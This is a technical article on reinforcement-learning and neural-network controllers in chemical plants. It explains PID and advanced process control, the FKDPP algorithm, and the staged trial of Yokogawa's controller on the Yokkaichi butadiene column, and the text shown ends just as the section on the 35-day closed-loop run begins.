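# Reinforcement-learning and neural closed-loop controllers in chemical plants and refineries

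## How plants are controlled, and what closing the loop means

Process control means keeping the temperatures, pressures, flows, levels and compositions in a plant close to the values its operators want. In chemical plants and refineries, automatic controllers do most of this, and engineers have written the rules for nearly all of them. Some plants now also run controllers whose rules come from machine learning, and a few report that these controllers move valves or targets without a person approving each move. The best-known cases come from two companies. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, has put reinforcement-learning controllers on a distillation column at Yokkaichi in Japan and in Saudi Aramco's gas plant at Fadhili. Imubit, an American company, sells neural-network optimizers to refineries. Most of the evidence about these controllers comes from the vendors and their customers.

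The significance of such a report depends on how much of the plant was already automated and which part of the work the learned controller took over. A single distillation column can illustrate both.

### The column

A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates liquids by their boiling points. The feed enters partway up. A heat exchanger at the base, called the reboiler, boils the liquid with steam or waste heat from elsewhere in the plant. The vapour becomes richer in the lighter substance as it rises, and a condenser at the top turns it back into liquid. Part of this liquid leaves as the top product, and the rest runs back down the column as reflux. The heavier liquid collects at the base and leaves as the bottom product.

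The operator has to control the liquid level at the base and the purity of the products. The level matters because it measures inventory. King, an independent consultant, writes in the tutorial *Practical Process Control Part 10* that any control scheme must first maintain the mass balance. Whatever enters as feed must leave as product, and a drifting level means that the two don't match. The 2005 explosion at the Texas City refinery is an extreme case. According to Control Engineering's *Texas City refinery accident investigation*, staff starting up a 164-foot column pumped liquid in for almost three hours without drawing any out, until the level was at least 20 times higher than it should have been. They had not switched on the automatic level control that the start-up procedure required.

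Making a purer product takes more energy because it requires more boiling and more reflux. In *The dos and don'ts of distillation column control*, Skogestad (2006) defines the quantity to minimize as the cost of the feed, minus the value of the products, plus the cost of energy. He concludes that the more valuable product should be kept exactly at its purity limit. If buyers accept methanol with 2% water, a plant that ships it with 1% gives away methanol it could have sold. But a column whose purity fluctuates would sometimes cross the limit if run right at it, so operators keep a margin, which uses extra steam. A steadier column needs a smaller margin, which is one of the main ways better control saves energy.

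### From the valve upwards

*Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016), a primer from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, divides plant control into four tiers. The lowest is the field devices, which on the column are the level gauge, thermometers, flow meters and valves. Above them are the regulatory loops. Each loop compares one measurement with a setpoint (the target value) and adjusts one manipulated variable, usually a valve opening. The loops run in the distributed control system (DCS), the plant's main control computers, which also run the operators' screens.

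Nearly all of these loops use the same formula, proportional-integral-derivative or PID control. Lecture notes from the University of South Australia cite a 2002 Honeywell study that found it in 97% of more than 11,000 regulatory controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper. Take the simplest arrangement on the column, in which the level at the base sets the opening of the bottom-product valve. The controller computes the opening u from the error e, here the measured level minus the setpoint (many textbooks reverse the sign):

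u = u₀ + K × [ e + (1/Ti) × ∫ e dt + Td × de/dt ]

The valve's starting opening is u₀, and an engineer chooses the gain K, the integral time Ti and the derivative time Td. Suppose K is 2, Ti is 10 minutes, Td is 1 minute, the valve started at 40%, and the level setpoint is 50%. The level has stood at 52% for five minutes and has just begun to climb by half a point a minute. The proportional term is 2 × 2, or 4 points of valve opening. The error has accumulated to 2 × 5 = 10, so the integral term is 2 × 10/10, or 2 points. The derivative term is 2 × 1 × 0.5, or 1 point. Adding the three terms to the starting opening gives 40 + 4 + 2 + 1, so the valve opens to 47%.

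King's *Practical Process Control Part 3* uses a level loop to explain why the proportional term alone cannot hold a level at its setpoint when the inflow changes. If more liquid flows in, the outflow has to rise by the same amount before the level can settle. A purely proportional controller holds the valve further open only while there is an error, so the level settles away from its setpoint. The integral term keeps moving the valve until the error is zero, and the derivative term responds to the speed of the change before the error grows.

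In cascade control, a slow outer PID loop outputs the setpoint for a fast inner loop instead of a valve opening. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) describes this arrangement as common in the chemical industry. On the column, a temperature controller may set a target of 10 tonnes of steam an hour, and a flow controller then moves the steam valve until the meter reads 10.

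Advanced process control (APC), the third tier, adjusts many setpoints together, usually through model predictive control. The software uses a mathematical model of how each setpoint affects each measurement. It computes the series of moves with the best predicted result within the plant's limits, carries out only the first move, and then repeats the calculation with fresh measurements. Most of these models are linear, so doubling a move doubles its predicted effect. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) notes that the method relies heavily on an accurate model. Imubit's *Improving fluid catalytic cracking (FCC) yields with closed-loop AI*, an article about the refinery units that crack heavy oil into gasoline, goes further. It argues that a linear model describes the unit at one point in time, becomes less accurate as feed and catalyst change, and takes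 a lot of labour to re-tune. Imubit sells the alternative, but the academic paper supports the core of its criticism. The fourth tier, production control, coordinates the APC of several units for the profit of the whole site.

The safety instrumented system is separate from all four tiers. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it brings the plant to a safe state whatever the controllers are doing. On the column, a separate high-level sensor might shut off the feed. *Functional safety*, guidance from the British safety regulator HSE, contrasts such systems with basic control systems like a DCS, which engineers normally design for output and flexibility. In *Control systems*, HSE asks for enough independence between protection and control that a common fault does not disable both. According to the same guidance, an operator typically fails to take the correct action about one time in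 ten, even in a well-designed system, so a person watching a screen is a much weaker safeguard than a separate shutdown system.

### Why some valves stay in manual

Operators still work some valves by hand. Staff at Yokkaichi said in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* that they had tried to automate two valves on their column with the DCS and with APC but failed, which is plausible given the physics of a column.

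Controlling the level by changing the reboiler heat is difficult, and King would use it only on columns whose bottom flow is too small to control the level. More heat should eventually lower the level by boiling away more liquid, but it first causes a burst of vapour bubbles in the reboiler, which push liquid into the column and raise the level. A PID controller responds to the rise by adding still more heat, and the loop becomes unstable unless the controller is tuned to act extremely slowly. The reboiler also adds a delay.

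With a second valve, so that waste heat and steam both boil the liquid, many pairs of valve openings will hold the same level, but a single PID loop has only one output. Two independent loops controlling the same level can work against each other, each correcting for the other's corrections. The operator's choice of pair also matters because steam costs far more than waste heat, and because any change in total heat also shifts the purity.

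Cold rain also takes heat out of the column and its pipework, so less liquid boils, and an operator has to replace that heat before the instruments show how much was lost. Yokogawa (2022) describes experienced operators switching off automatic control when rain suddenly changes the air temperature, and calls this a common problem at many companies' plants. A practised operator can wait out a misleading first rise in the level, or add steam when the rain starts.

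Conventional control might also have done the job. Skogestad (2026), in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, argues that academics, himself included until about ten years ago, underrated what PID loops can do with simple switching logic. In his split-parallel control, two manipulated variables each have their own controller for the same measurement, with slightly different setpoints. In one of his examples, a compressor holds the pressure in a gas separator at 70 bar. When the compressor reaches full speed, the pressure drifts up, and at 71 bar a second controller begins to close the feed valve. On the column, by analogy, waste heat would hold the level at one setpoint, and steam would be added only once the waste-heat valve was fully open and the level had risen to a second, higher setpoint.

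Skogestad's evidence comes from simulations of a separator and a cattle barn, and he grants that the stability of such switching schemes is not fully understood. He has not shown that his method would have worked at Yokkaichi. But Yokogawa also claims more than its evidence supports when it says the task was "beyond the capabilities of existing control methods". Its evidence is that one plant's engineers tried the DCS and APC and did not succeed.

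### What the system writes to, and who approves the move

Reports of "autonomous" control often conflate two questions. One is where the learned system's output goes. It may go straight to a valve, so that the learned system does the job of the PID loop, or to a setpoint, which PID or APC underneath must still reach and hold. If the software stops, a PID loop keeps holding the last setpoint, whereas a valve with no loop behind it stays where it was while the level drifts, until an operator or a backup controller takes over. A bad setpoint can still do harm, because the PID loop will follow it.

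In advisory mode, the learned system recommends a value and a person decides whether to enter it. In closed loop, the system sends the value to the plant without that approval, usually with a person watching and within limits that people have set. Control textbooks use "closed loop" more broadly, for any controller that acts on feedback, and in that sense PID loops have been closed for decades.

The answers combine freely, and each of the four combinations has occurred:

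| | A person enters each move | The system enters each move and a person watches |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is a valve opening** | Yokkaichi, early in the trial: operators typed the recommended valve openings into the DCS | Yokkaichi, from January 2022: the controller moved two valves itself |
| **Output is a setpoint** | Imubit's usual first stage: the model posts setpoint changes for operators to judge | Imubit's later stage: the model writes setpoints to APC or the DCS within operators' limits |

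Yokogawa distinguishes three types of AI: AI that enters the manipulated variable, AI that enters setpoints, and AI that proposes setpoints to operators. It reserves the term "autonomous control" for the first. The distinction affects its best-known claim, that the Yokkaichi trial was a world first. In a footnote, Yokogawa bases this claim on its February 2022 survey of AI that directly changes the manipulated variable in a chemical plant, so a neural controller that had been writing setpoints for years would not contradict it.

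A plant may let a learned controller run in closed loop for a trial, with extra staff on hand and a set end date, or give it standing permission to run as part of normal operation. The 35-day run at Yokkaichi in early 2022 was a trial. A year later, Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had officially adopted the controller.

### What reinforcement learning and neural networks contribute

Reinforcement learning is a way of obtaining the control rule. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, set the problem up in discrete time steps. At each step the plant is in a state x, which on the column would include the level, the temperatures and the flows. The controller applies an action u, say the openings of the two heating valves, and the plant moves to a new state, partly by chance because feed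 and weather vary. Every step carries a cost φ. A policy π is a rule that gives an action for each state, and training searches for the policy with the lowest expected total:

minimize over π: E[ φ(x₀, u₀, x₁) + φ(x₁, u₁, x₂) + … ]

Many engineers flip the sign of the cost and maximize it as a reward. For the column, the cost of a step might be one unit for each point of level error, a tenth of a unit for each point of steam-valve opening, and a hundred units if the product misses its specification. Engineers choose these weights, which set the trade-off between using less steam and keeping the level steady. The method suits a reboiler because it adds up costs over time. Adding heat to a column that is too full raises the level at first and lowers it later. If training scored each move only by the level one minute later, it would favour policies that never add heat in this situation, but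 the same move scores well over an hour.

For safety, the trial and error normally takes place on a plant simulator, as *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* notes. Errors in the simulator can then carry over into the policy. Bloor and colleagues add a theoretical caution that standard reinforcement learning does not by itself guarantee that the loop will be stable or that the measurement will settle exactly on its setpoint. In an ordinary PID controller, the integral term is there to remove any lasting gap between the measurement and the setpoint.

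A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, which a training program tunes until the outputs fit the data. In a plant, it can serve as a process model that predicts the next hour's levels and purities from the past hour's measurements and proposed control moves. It can represent nonlinear relations, and an optimizer can use it to search for the setpoints with the best predicted result. Imubit describes a model of this general kind, trained on the unit's own operating history and guided by physical first principles. The guidance matters because plant history reflects operators' habits as well as the equipment's behaviour. If operators have always added steam when the level was high, a model fitted carelessly to those records may wrongly predict that adding steam raises the level.

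Reinforcement learning also usually uses neural networks, to represent the policy or estimate the long-term value of an action, but it doesn't require them. Bloor and colleagues report a version that instead uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that makes estimates based on similarity to earlier data points, and that needed fewer samples than a deep neural network. A plant can therefore have a reinforcement-learning controller without a neural network, or a conventional optimizer that uses a neural model of the process. It can also combine reinforcement learning and neural networks, as when engineers train a policy by trial and error on a neural model of the plant.

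## The reinforcement-learning algorithm in Yokogawa's controller

Yokogawa's controller uses Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that works without a deep neural network. Researchers developed it in stages. In *Dynamic Policy Programming*, Azar, Gómez and Kappen (2010) proposed a rule for changing a policy gradually. In 2017, Cui, Matsubara and Sugimoto added a kernel approximation for robots with many sensors and joints. In 2018, Matsubara's group at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology worked with Yokogawa to add the factorial step for plants with many valves. They published it in a conference paper, *Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming for Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant Model Control*.

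### States, moves and rewards

The experiment with the most fully published set-up is a small water-level test, which Yokogawa dates to 2019. *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control* (Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara, 2020) describes the equipment, a training rig with three tanks. A pump lifts water into the top tank, and the water drains through the middle and bottom tanks back to a reservoir. The controller must keep the bottom tank 30% full by adjusting the valve that feeds the top tank. This is difficult to do by hand because a valve change takes a while to affect the bottom tank.

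The state consists of six readings: the three levels, the flow in the main pipe, the flow in a second pipe that can add disturbances, and the valve's position. Every two seconds the controller picks one of five moves, which change the valve opening by −3, −1, 0, +1 or +3 percentage points. After each move it receives a reward:

R = 0.1 × (30 − |level − 30|)

On each move, the controller scores 3 points for a level of 30%, 2.5 for a level of 25%, and none for an empty tank. A trial lasts 200 moves, so keeping the level at the 30% target throughout would score 600. The rig has only one valve to control, so Takami and colleagues used the 2017 kernel version of the algorithm, without the factorial step.

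### Changing the policy in small steps

For every state x and move u, the algorithm keeps a number Ψ(x,u), called the action preference. A softmax formula turns the preferences in a state into the probabilities with which the policy π picks each move:

π(u|x) = exp(η Ψ(x,u)) / Σᵥ exp(η Ψ(x,v))

The sum runs over all the moves v available in that state. The constant η is the inverse temperature, and a higher η concentrates the probability on the moves with the highest preferences. For example, if the moves "close", "hold" and "open" have preferences 1, 0.5 and 0, and η is 2, the exponentials are exp(2) = 7.39, exp(1) = 2.72 and exp(0) = 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The policy usually closes the valve but opens it about one time in eleven, which provides data that can be used to improve the policy.

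Training then revises the preferences. In the version that Azar and colleagues analyse, the update is:

Ψ_new(x,u) = Ψ(x,u) + r(x,u) + γ E[M(x′)] − M(x)

Here r is the reward, x′ is the next state, and E is the average over possible next states. M(x) is the average preference in state x, weighted by the current probabilities; in the example, M(x) is 0.79. The discount γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.95, a reward 14 steps away counts for about half as much as an immediate one.

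The terms r + γ E[M(x′)] estimate the move's immediate and future reward. Subtracting M(x) compares this with the policy's average from the same state, so the move's preference rises if it is better than average and falls if it is worse. Subtracting the same M(x) for every move doesn't change the probabilities in that state, but it stops the preferences from growing without limit.

Suppose the latest data put "open" 0.5 ahead of both other moves. Its preference rises by 0.5 relative to theirs, and its probability rises from 0.09 to 0.21. Two more rounds with the same lead raise the probability to 0.42 and then to 0.67. A greedy method, which always adopts the move that looks best in the latest round, would have switched completely to "open" after the first round.

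Azar and colleagues derive this behaviour by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The penalty is 1/η times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a new policy π departs from an old one π₀:

KL = Σᵤ π(u|x) log[ π(u|x) / π₀(u|x) ]

In the example, the first small step has a divergence of about 0.07, while jumping straight to choosing "open" every time would have a divergence of 2.41. The policy that best balances reward and penalty multiplies each old probability by a factor that depends on how well the move did, so the old policy carries over into the new one.

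This can save trials because the data from any one trial are noisy. A lucky disturbance may make a poor move look good, and a greedy method would then use that move in the next trial before discovering the mistake. Preferences combine the evidence from all rounds, so errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. Azar and colleagues prove that their method's shortfall depends on the average of the errors over all rounds, whereas the standard bounds for older methods depend on the largest errors that keep recurring. On test problems such as machine replacement and finding a path through a grid, their method beat the others they tried by a wide margin.

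Averaging cancels errors only if they behave like random noise. If a plant simulator always underestimates the delay in a reboiler, every round contains the same error and averaging does not remove it. The theory also does not predict how many trials a plant will need. For the case without errors, Azar and colleagues give a bound on the shortfall that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of rounds. But with γ at 0.95 and 30 rounds, the bound is still almost a hundred times the largest total reward any policy could collect, so the evidence for fast learning has to come from experiments.

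### From one valve to a whole plant

A table of preferences would be too large to fill in, even for the water tanks. Dividing each of the six readings into 20 bands gives 64 million states, and five possible moves in each state make 320 million preferences. Thirty trials of 200 moves each fill in at most 6,000 of them.

The kernel approximation fills the gaps by similarity. A kernel k(x, xᵢ) is a function that is close to 1 when two states are alike and close to 0 when they are far apart. In its simplest form, the approximation computes the preference in a new state from the states xᵢ that the controller visited in training:

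Ψ(x,u) ≈ Σᵢ wᵢ(u) × k(x, xᵢ)

Training sets the weights w. If opening the valve worked at a level of 28%, the controller will also favour opening it at 28.5%, without having tried it there. A common kernel falls to 0.61 at a distance of one "width", which the engineer chooses, and to 0.01 at three widths. Far from all the training data, the preferences are therefore nearly zero, and the controller has almost no basis for choosing between moves.

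Comparing every state with every other takes more and more computation as data accumulate, since 6,000 stored states make 36 million pairs. In *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020), Zhu, Cui and colleagues addressed this with a method called Fast-food, which approximates the kernel with a fixed number of randomly generated features. They named the resulting variant Factorial Fast-food Dynamic Policy Programming.

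The factorial step reduces the number of moves the algorithm has to learn about. Four valves with five moves each have 625 (5⁴) joint moves, and ten valves have almost ten million. If the algorithm handles each valve separately, it has to learn about only 20 valve-move pairs for four valves and 50 for ten.

Handling valves separately loses information about how they interact. Suppose a column needs one more step of heat, which either the waste-heat valve or the steam valve could supply. Opening one of them earns 1 point, and opening both or neither earns nothing. If each valve opens half the time, then for each valve, opening it and leaving it alone both earn 0.5 on average. A table of joint moves would show that opening exactly one valve is best, but the separate averages don't favour either choice for either valve. A penalty for steam use in the reward would settle this case in favour of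 waste heat, but subtler interactions may have no such simple fix. *Local control is all you need*, a later study that also splits one large policy into local ones, has the local policies share their actions and pass messages. It reports better scores and faster learning than its baselines on a vinyl acetate plant and on robot tasks.

The 2018 and 2020 FKDPP studies also simulated a plant that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of paints and glues. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* reports that the Fast-food variant learned a stable policy on a commercial simulator with reasonable computing resources, increased the output of vinyl acetate, and performed comparably to a state-of-the-art method. According to the paper, the algorithm had no knowledge of the plant model. This is true of the algorithm but not of the whole project, because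 the simulator was itself a detailed plant model that engineers had built.

Yokogawa says that the 2018 conference recognized FKDPP as the first reinforcement-learning AI in the world that can be used in plant management, and cites the conference paper itself as support. Acceptance at a conference is weak evidence for that claim, especially since the developers had tried the method on a model of a plant.

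### What happened in the water tanks

Takami and colleagues trained their controller on the physical rig. They drained the bottom tank before every trial, updated the policy after it, and stopped after 30 trials, which took about four hours. They repeated this procedure ten times in each of two settings. In the first, the controller took one set of six readings before each move. In the second, it took four sets half a second apart and used all 24 numbers as the state. They used a PID controller on the same rig as the baseline.

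| Controller | Time to settle near the target | Average level afterwards (target 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 208 seconds | 29.96% |
| Reinforcement learning, one set of readings | did not settle | 26.56% ± 11.95 |
| Reinforcement learning, four sets of readings | 82 seconds | 31.36% ± 1.49 |

With four sets of readings, the learned controller settled in well under half the time PID took and hardly overshot. After settling, it averaged 1.36 points above the setpoint, compared with 0.04 below for PID. This fits Bloor and colleagues' caution that a learned policy may not settle exactly on its setpoint.

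The baseline was also fairly easy to beat. Takami and colleagues tuned the PID controller with Ziegler and Nichols's 1942 rule, which is known for producing overshoot, and overshoot was why the PID loop took so long. A gentler tuning might have narrowed the gap. The comparison covers only filling the tank from empty. It leaves out rejecting disturbances, which is most of what a level controller does in a running plant, even though the rig has a pipe for adding them.

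The controller failed with one set of readings and succeeded with four in a row, although the algorithm, the reward and the number of trials were the same. A likely explanation is that one set gives little indication of how fast the levels are rising or falling. Whoever sets up the controller has to get such choices right before the 30 trials begin.

Yokogawa, which sells the controller, has since reported similar comparisons. Hiroaki Kanokogi, one of the algorithm's inventors, said in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022) that FKDPP stabilized processes "1/2 to 1/3 quicker" than PID in a variety of experiments, without overshooting. OGN News relays Yokogawa's account of a demonstration in which an auto-tuned PID controller took about 30 minutes to settle and the learned controller took about 10.

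### Why the reward matters

The reward is the only way the engineers tell the algorithm what they want. In Yokogawa's 2023 announcement, Matsubara calls the reward's design "the key to reinforcement learning" and credits the controller's reliability to the process-control knowledge built into it.

In the water tanks, the reward depended only on how far the level was from 30%. It included no penalty for opening the valve quickly, and the trained policy opened it fully at the start of a trial, then began closing it before the water reached the target. This works well for filling a tank, but on a distillation column a sudden rush of heat could upset the purity, so engineers might add a penalty for large valve movements. The water-tank reward also treats a level ten points too high the same as one ten points too low, although flooding a real vessel and running it dry can have very different consequences.

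Small changes in the weights can also change the policy's behaviour. Under the illustrative column weights in the previous section, a policy would let the level drift by a point if that saved more than ten points of steam-valve opening. If the weight on steam were ten times higher, the policy would accept the same drift to save anything over one point. If an engineer sets the steam weight too high, the controller will save energy by letting the level drift.

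Penalties can also discourage the policy from approaching a limit. In Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), Yokogawa consultant Karthik Gopalakrishnan describes engineers defining boundaries for the control parameters and a coded penalty that grows as the process moves away from the desired outcome. A policy may still incur the penalty if rewards elsewhere outweigh it, so a limit that the controller must never cross has to be enforced outside the reward.

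### Whether the controller keeps learning on the plant

*Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025), an article by staff of Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, describes how FKDPP is trained before it is installed. A customer supplies about two years of operating data, software uses deep learning to build a simulator from them, FKDPP trains on the simulator, and engineers install the finished model at the site. The article also says that the model on the Yokkaichi column resumed work after a shutdown without retraining. Some of Yokogawa's marketing nevertheless suggests that the controller learns as it runs. The same article, for example, compares FKDPP to an engineer who never sleeps and is "constantly learning".

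Other accounts match this second description. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), a report sponsored by Yokogawa, says that the Yokkaichi team built a simulator to avoid training on the production plant. Gopalakrishnan says that Yokogawa trains its agents on an off-site system and installs a small program that exchanges data with the plant's DCS. According to Yokogawa, a new version of the model went into service at Yokkaichi in April 2022. Plant staff later said that they were building another, and that they could go straight back to the current one if the new one didn't work.

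Yokogawa probably deploys a frozen policy and replaces it when engineers have a better one. These accounts do not explicitly state that learning is switched off on the live column, but building a new version and keeping the old one as a fallback makes most sense if each version is fixed while it runs. "Adapting in real time" would then mean that the policy responds to new measurements, as a PID controller does, without changing the rule that produces its responses. Freezing the policy lets engineers test the exact version that will run, but the policy will not adjust its rule to compensate if the column changes, for instance through fouling.

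### Few trials, explainability and robustness

The water-tank experiment supports Yokogawa's claim that FKDPP learns in about 30 trials, but each trial contained 200 valve moves, for a total of 6,000. According to Control Global, operators at Yokkaichi used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes. At that pace, 30 trials would occupy the column for 1,500 hours, or about two months, and many of the early moves would be bad, so even a method that needs few trials still needs a simulator.

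The trial count also leaves out the work around the trials. Kanokogi attributes the small number partly to the plant-control knowledge that Yokogawa's engineers built into the algorithm. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control*, a 2022 follow-up on the simulated vinyl acetate plant by members of the same research team, says that much of the time spent getting a reinforcement-learning algorithm to work goes to trial and error such as parameter tuning. It proposes a more cautious update that keeps improving the policy even when the settings are poor. Gopalakrishnan estimates that a typical project takes one to two years, mostly because of testing and validation, so quick learning shortens only one part of it.

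Yokogawa also lists "explainable operation" among FKDPP's benefits. An engineer can read off the algorithm's preference for each move and, because the kernel works by similarity, could trace it back to the training states that contributed most. This would show which past situations led the controller to open a valve, but not the physical reason why opening it was right. The papers on the algorithm do not test whether such explanations help anyone. At Yokkaichi, staff told Yokogawa that the controller sometimes makes valve moves "that humans would never think of", and operators phoned during the first run to ask whether they could stop the controller. Control Global reports that the team sent a model back for more training when its behaviour was hard to explain, so some of the explainability came from people rejecting versions they could not follow.

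Robustness can mean that training reliably produces a good policy, or that a finished policy copes with conditions it was not trained on. The water-tank results on training are mixed. Ten repeats with four sets of readings came out nearly alike, but ten with one set varied widely. Yokogawa has launched a commercial package for edge controllers, small computers that run close to the equipment (Yokogawa, 2023). In its terms for the package, *AI Control Learning Service*, the company warns that learning "does not guarantee the generation of the best control model" and that performance varies with the equipment and the quality of the data. The standard package builds simulators with a single input and a single output, for which the factorial step makes no difference. Customers who need several inputs or outputs have to consult the company separately.

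A finished policy's ability to cope with new conditions depends mainly on how it handles differences between the simulator and the plant. Gopalakrishnan says that FKDPP avoids "overdependency on simulator accuracy". The early experiments could not test this because each controller ran where it had been trained, the vinyl acetate controllers on a simulator and the water-tank controller on a rig. The Yokkaichi column is much better evidence, because a simulator-trained policy ran there for about a year before the plant formally adopted it.

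It is unclear whether the same model ran for the whole year. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa cited as evidence of robustness that the same model could remain in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. It later said that a new version, with "even higher stability", started up after the shutdown in early 2022. Both statements can be true if the old model could have stayed in use but the engineers installed a better one anyway. In that case, most of the year of operation tested the new version.

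## The Yokkaichi distillation column: from simulator to routine operation

The column at Yokkaichi purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from other hydrocarbons that boil at nearly the same temperature. The chemical company JSR owned the plant when the project with Yokogawa began in August 2020. In April 2022 JSR sold its synthetic-rubber business to the oil company ENEOS, and the business became ENEOS Materials. About a third of JSR's employees moved with it, including Masataka Masutani, who headed production engineering. ENEOS has a separate, easily confused AI project on another butadiene unit, which has about 12 manipulated variables, compared with two for the Yokkaichi column.

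On 25 March 2022, three days after JSR and Yokogawa announced their 35-day run, JSR described the Yokkaichi project to a council at Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), where companies with high-pressure gas plants compare their progress on safety technology. METI's minutes of the meeting, *スマート保安官民協議会高圧ガス保安部会（第３回） 議事録* (2022), are no more independent than the press release, because JSR was reporting on its own project, but they include problems that the release left out.

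### The job the operators wanted to hand over

Operators adjusted the column's two heating valves about every 15 minutes. JSR told the council that PID control and APC had failed there because of outside disturbances and a fluctuating supply of waste heat, which made the column hard to model. Poor control wasted steam and led to off-specification product, which the plant had to purify again, using more energy.

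The controller was expected to save only about 70 person-days of labour a year, according to METI's *スマート保安事例集*, a casebook on projects that the ministry subsidized in fiscal 2020. If a person-day is eight hours, this comes to 560 hours, or about one minute for each of the year's 35,000 adjustments. The controller would spare operators an interruption four times an hour, day and night, and the chance of a wrong entry each time, but it would not replace a whole operator. The companies later described a lighter workload but gave no measured figure.

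Yoshiro Sakura, a production-technology manager at ENEOS Materials, explained the choice of column at Yokogawa's 2026 user conference. According to Control Global, the team looked for a process that still needed frequent manual work, had a clear control objective and useful data, and mattered enough for stability, quality and energy use. It did not want to replace PID or APC where they already worked well. This is a sensible way to pick a first project, but it means the new controller was an alternative to manual operation, so its success at Yokkaichi is weak evidence of how it would perform against a conventional loop that works.

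### Who did what

Keiichiro Kobuchi of Yokogawa proposed the project in 2020 to find out whether FKDPP could directly control part of a real plant. He knew Masutani from a committee that wrote METI's guidelines on assessing the reliability of AI in plant safety. According to Yokogawa, Masutani and his colleagues immediately thought of the butadiene unit. METI subsidized the project as one of 31 in its programme. The plant's Production Team 3, which was responsible for the column, took part from the start. Because of the pandemic, the two sides met online every week and first met in person at the final debriefing.

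According to Yokogawa's 2022 announcement, Yokogawa planned, built and maintained the AI system. JSR chose the control problem, supplied detailed information about the plant and evaluated whether the system was safe and valid. JSR also considered what safety systems a real plant would need before using an AI controller. Both companies worked on the connection to the existing DCS, which was a Yokogawa product.

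JSR owned the plant and was responsible for the evaluation, so it presumably made the final decision each time the controller gained more authority. In their accounts, the companies do not name the person or committee that approved each step or give any numerical pass marks.

The companies told the casebook's compilers that new technology can temporarily burden the people who run a plant, and that a project succeeds only if those people are convinced. The companies therefore held a workshop for everyone involved and tried to answer worries about product quality one by one.

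### From the simulator to the valves

JSR presented the project to the council as five steps, numbered 0 to 4. The meeting slides on these steps (JSR, 2022) carry Yokogawa's copyright notice, so Yokogawa probably devised the scheme, either alone or with JSR. The table adds the two later stages.

| Stage | Who moved the two valves | Published basis for going further |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0: build a simulator | Operators | The simulator's match with past operating records |
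| Step 1: train on the simulator | Operators | The best result among the trained models, compared with past data |
| Step 2: connect the AI to live data | Operators | Safety checks on live data and two years of records |
| Step 3: the AI recommends, for three months | Operators, entering the AI's values | The least variation among the versions tried |
| Step 4: closed loop, 17 January to 21 February 2022 | The AI | 35 days without manual valve moves, with product fit to ship |
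| Longer field test, after the maintenance shutdown | The AI | Almost a year of stable operation |
| Formal adoption, announced 30 March 2023 | The AI | – |

In its customer story, Yokogawa condenses Steps 0 to 4 into three steps: training on a simulator, evaluation with operators entering the values, and control of the real plant. The five-step version is more useful because it separates checks that can reveal different faults.

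For Step 0, engineers used a simulator from a Yokogawa subsidiary to model the column from its design data, then compared the model's results with past records. Because the records also reflect the condition of the equipment after years of use, the comparison could show where the model no longer matched the plant. Neither company has published how close the match was.

FKDPP then learned by trial and error on this simulator. JSR told the council that the simulator completed a month's worth of learning in a day, about 30 times faster than the real column. At that speed, the 30 trials that the previous section estimated would take two months on the column would take about two days. The team trained FKDPP several times and took the model with the best results to Step 2. This comparison showed only that the model was better than the others, so the later steps had to test whether it was good enough.

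In Step 2, the team installed the system at the plant, where it read live measurements without controlling anything. The engineers also ran the model on two years of past data. According to Yokogawa, they checked what the AI would have done when problems occurred and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. Sakura said in 2026 that the team trained a model further if its energy benefit was unclear.

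Such a check can catch an obviously bad recommendation but not a slow build-up of small errors. Suppose the AI recommends opening the steam valve slightly too far. The operator ignores the advice, the level stays where it was, and the AI's next recommendation starts from a column the operator has kept under control. The advice affects the measurements only when someone follows it.

### What three months of typing revealed

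In Step 3, which began in 2021, operators entered the AI's recommended valve openings into the DCS. At their old pace of one adjustment every 15 minutes, they would have had more than 8,000 recommendations to judge in three months. JSR told the council that product quality varied and the liquid level at the bottom of the column swung too much. The team analysed the model's behaviour and improved the model until the column ran more steadily, then chose the version with the least variation for closed-loop control.

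These problems are the best argument for the slow approach. The model had already been through the simulator, two years of records and a period on live data, and it still did not control the column well enough when operators followed its advice. If the team had gone straight from Step 2 to closed loop, the AI would have been moving the valves itself when the swings appeared. Yokogawa did not mention the swings in level in its announcement of the run or in its later customer story.

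JSR said that the chosen version still ran high in places compared with manual operation. The minutes do not record which reading was high, but it was most likely the bottom level. The water-tank controller had a similar offset. At Yokkaichi the team accepted the offset in return for steadiness. This is reasonable for a level, which can run somewhat high without harm as long as the product stays within specification.

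Accounts differ on how long this stage lasted. JSR told the council in 2022 that operators followed the AI's instructions for three months, while Sakura spoke in 2026 of six months with a human in the loop. The 2022 figure is probably more reliable for how long the typing lasted, because JSR gave it within a few months afterwards. Sakura's six months may also include the live-data checks of Step 2 or the time spent reworking the model.

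Manual entry also left the timing of closed-loop valve moves untested. A person types one value and then the other, perhaps some time after the AI has calculated them, whereas in closed loop the AI can change both valves together. If it also moves them more often than every 15 minutes, the pattern of moves differs from the one the operators tried. The companies' accounts do not state how often the controller moves the valves in closed loop.

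### The 35 days

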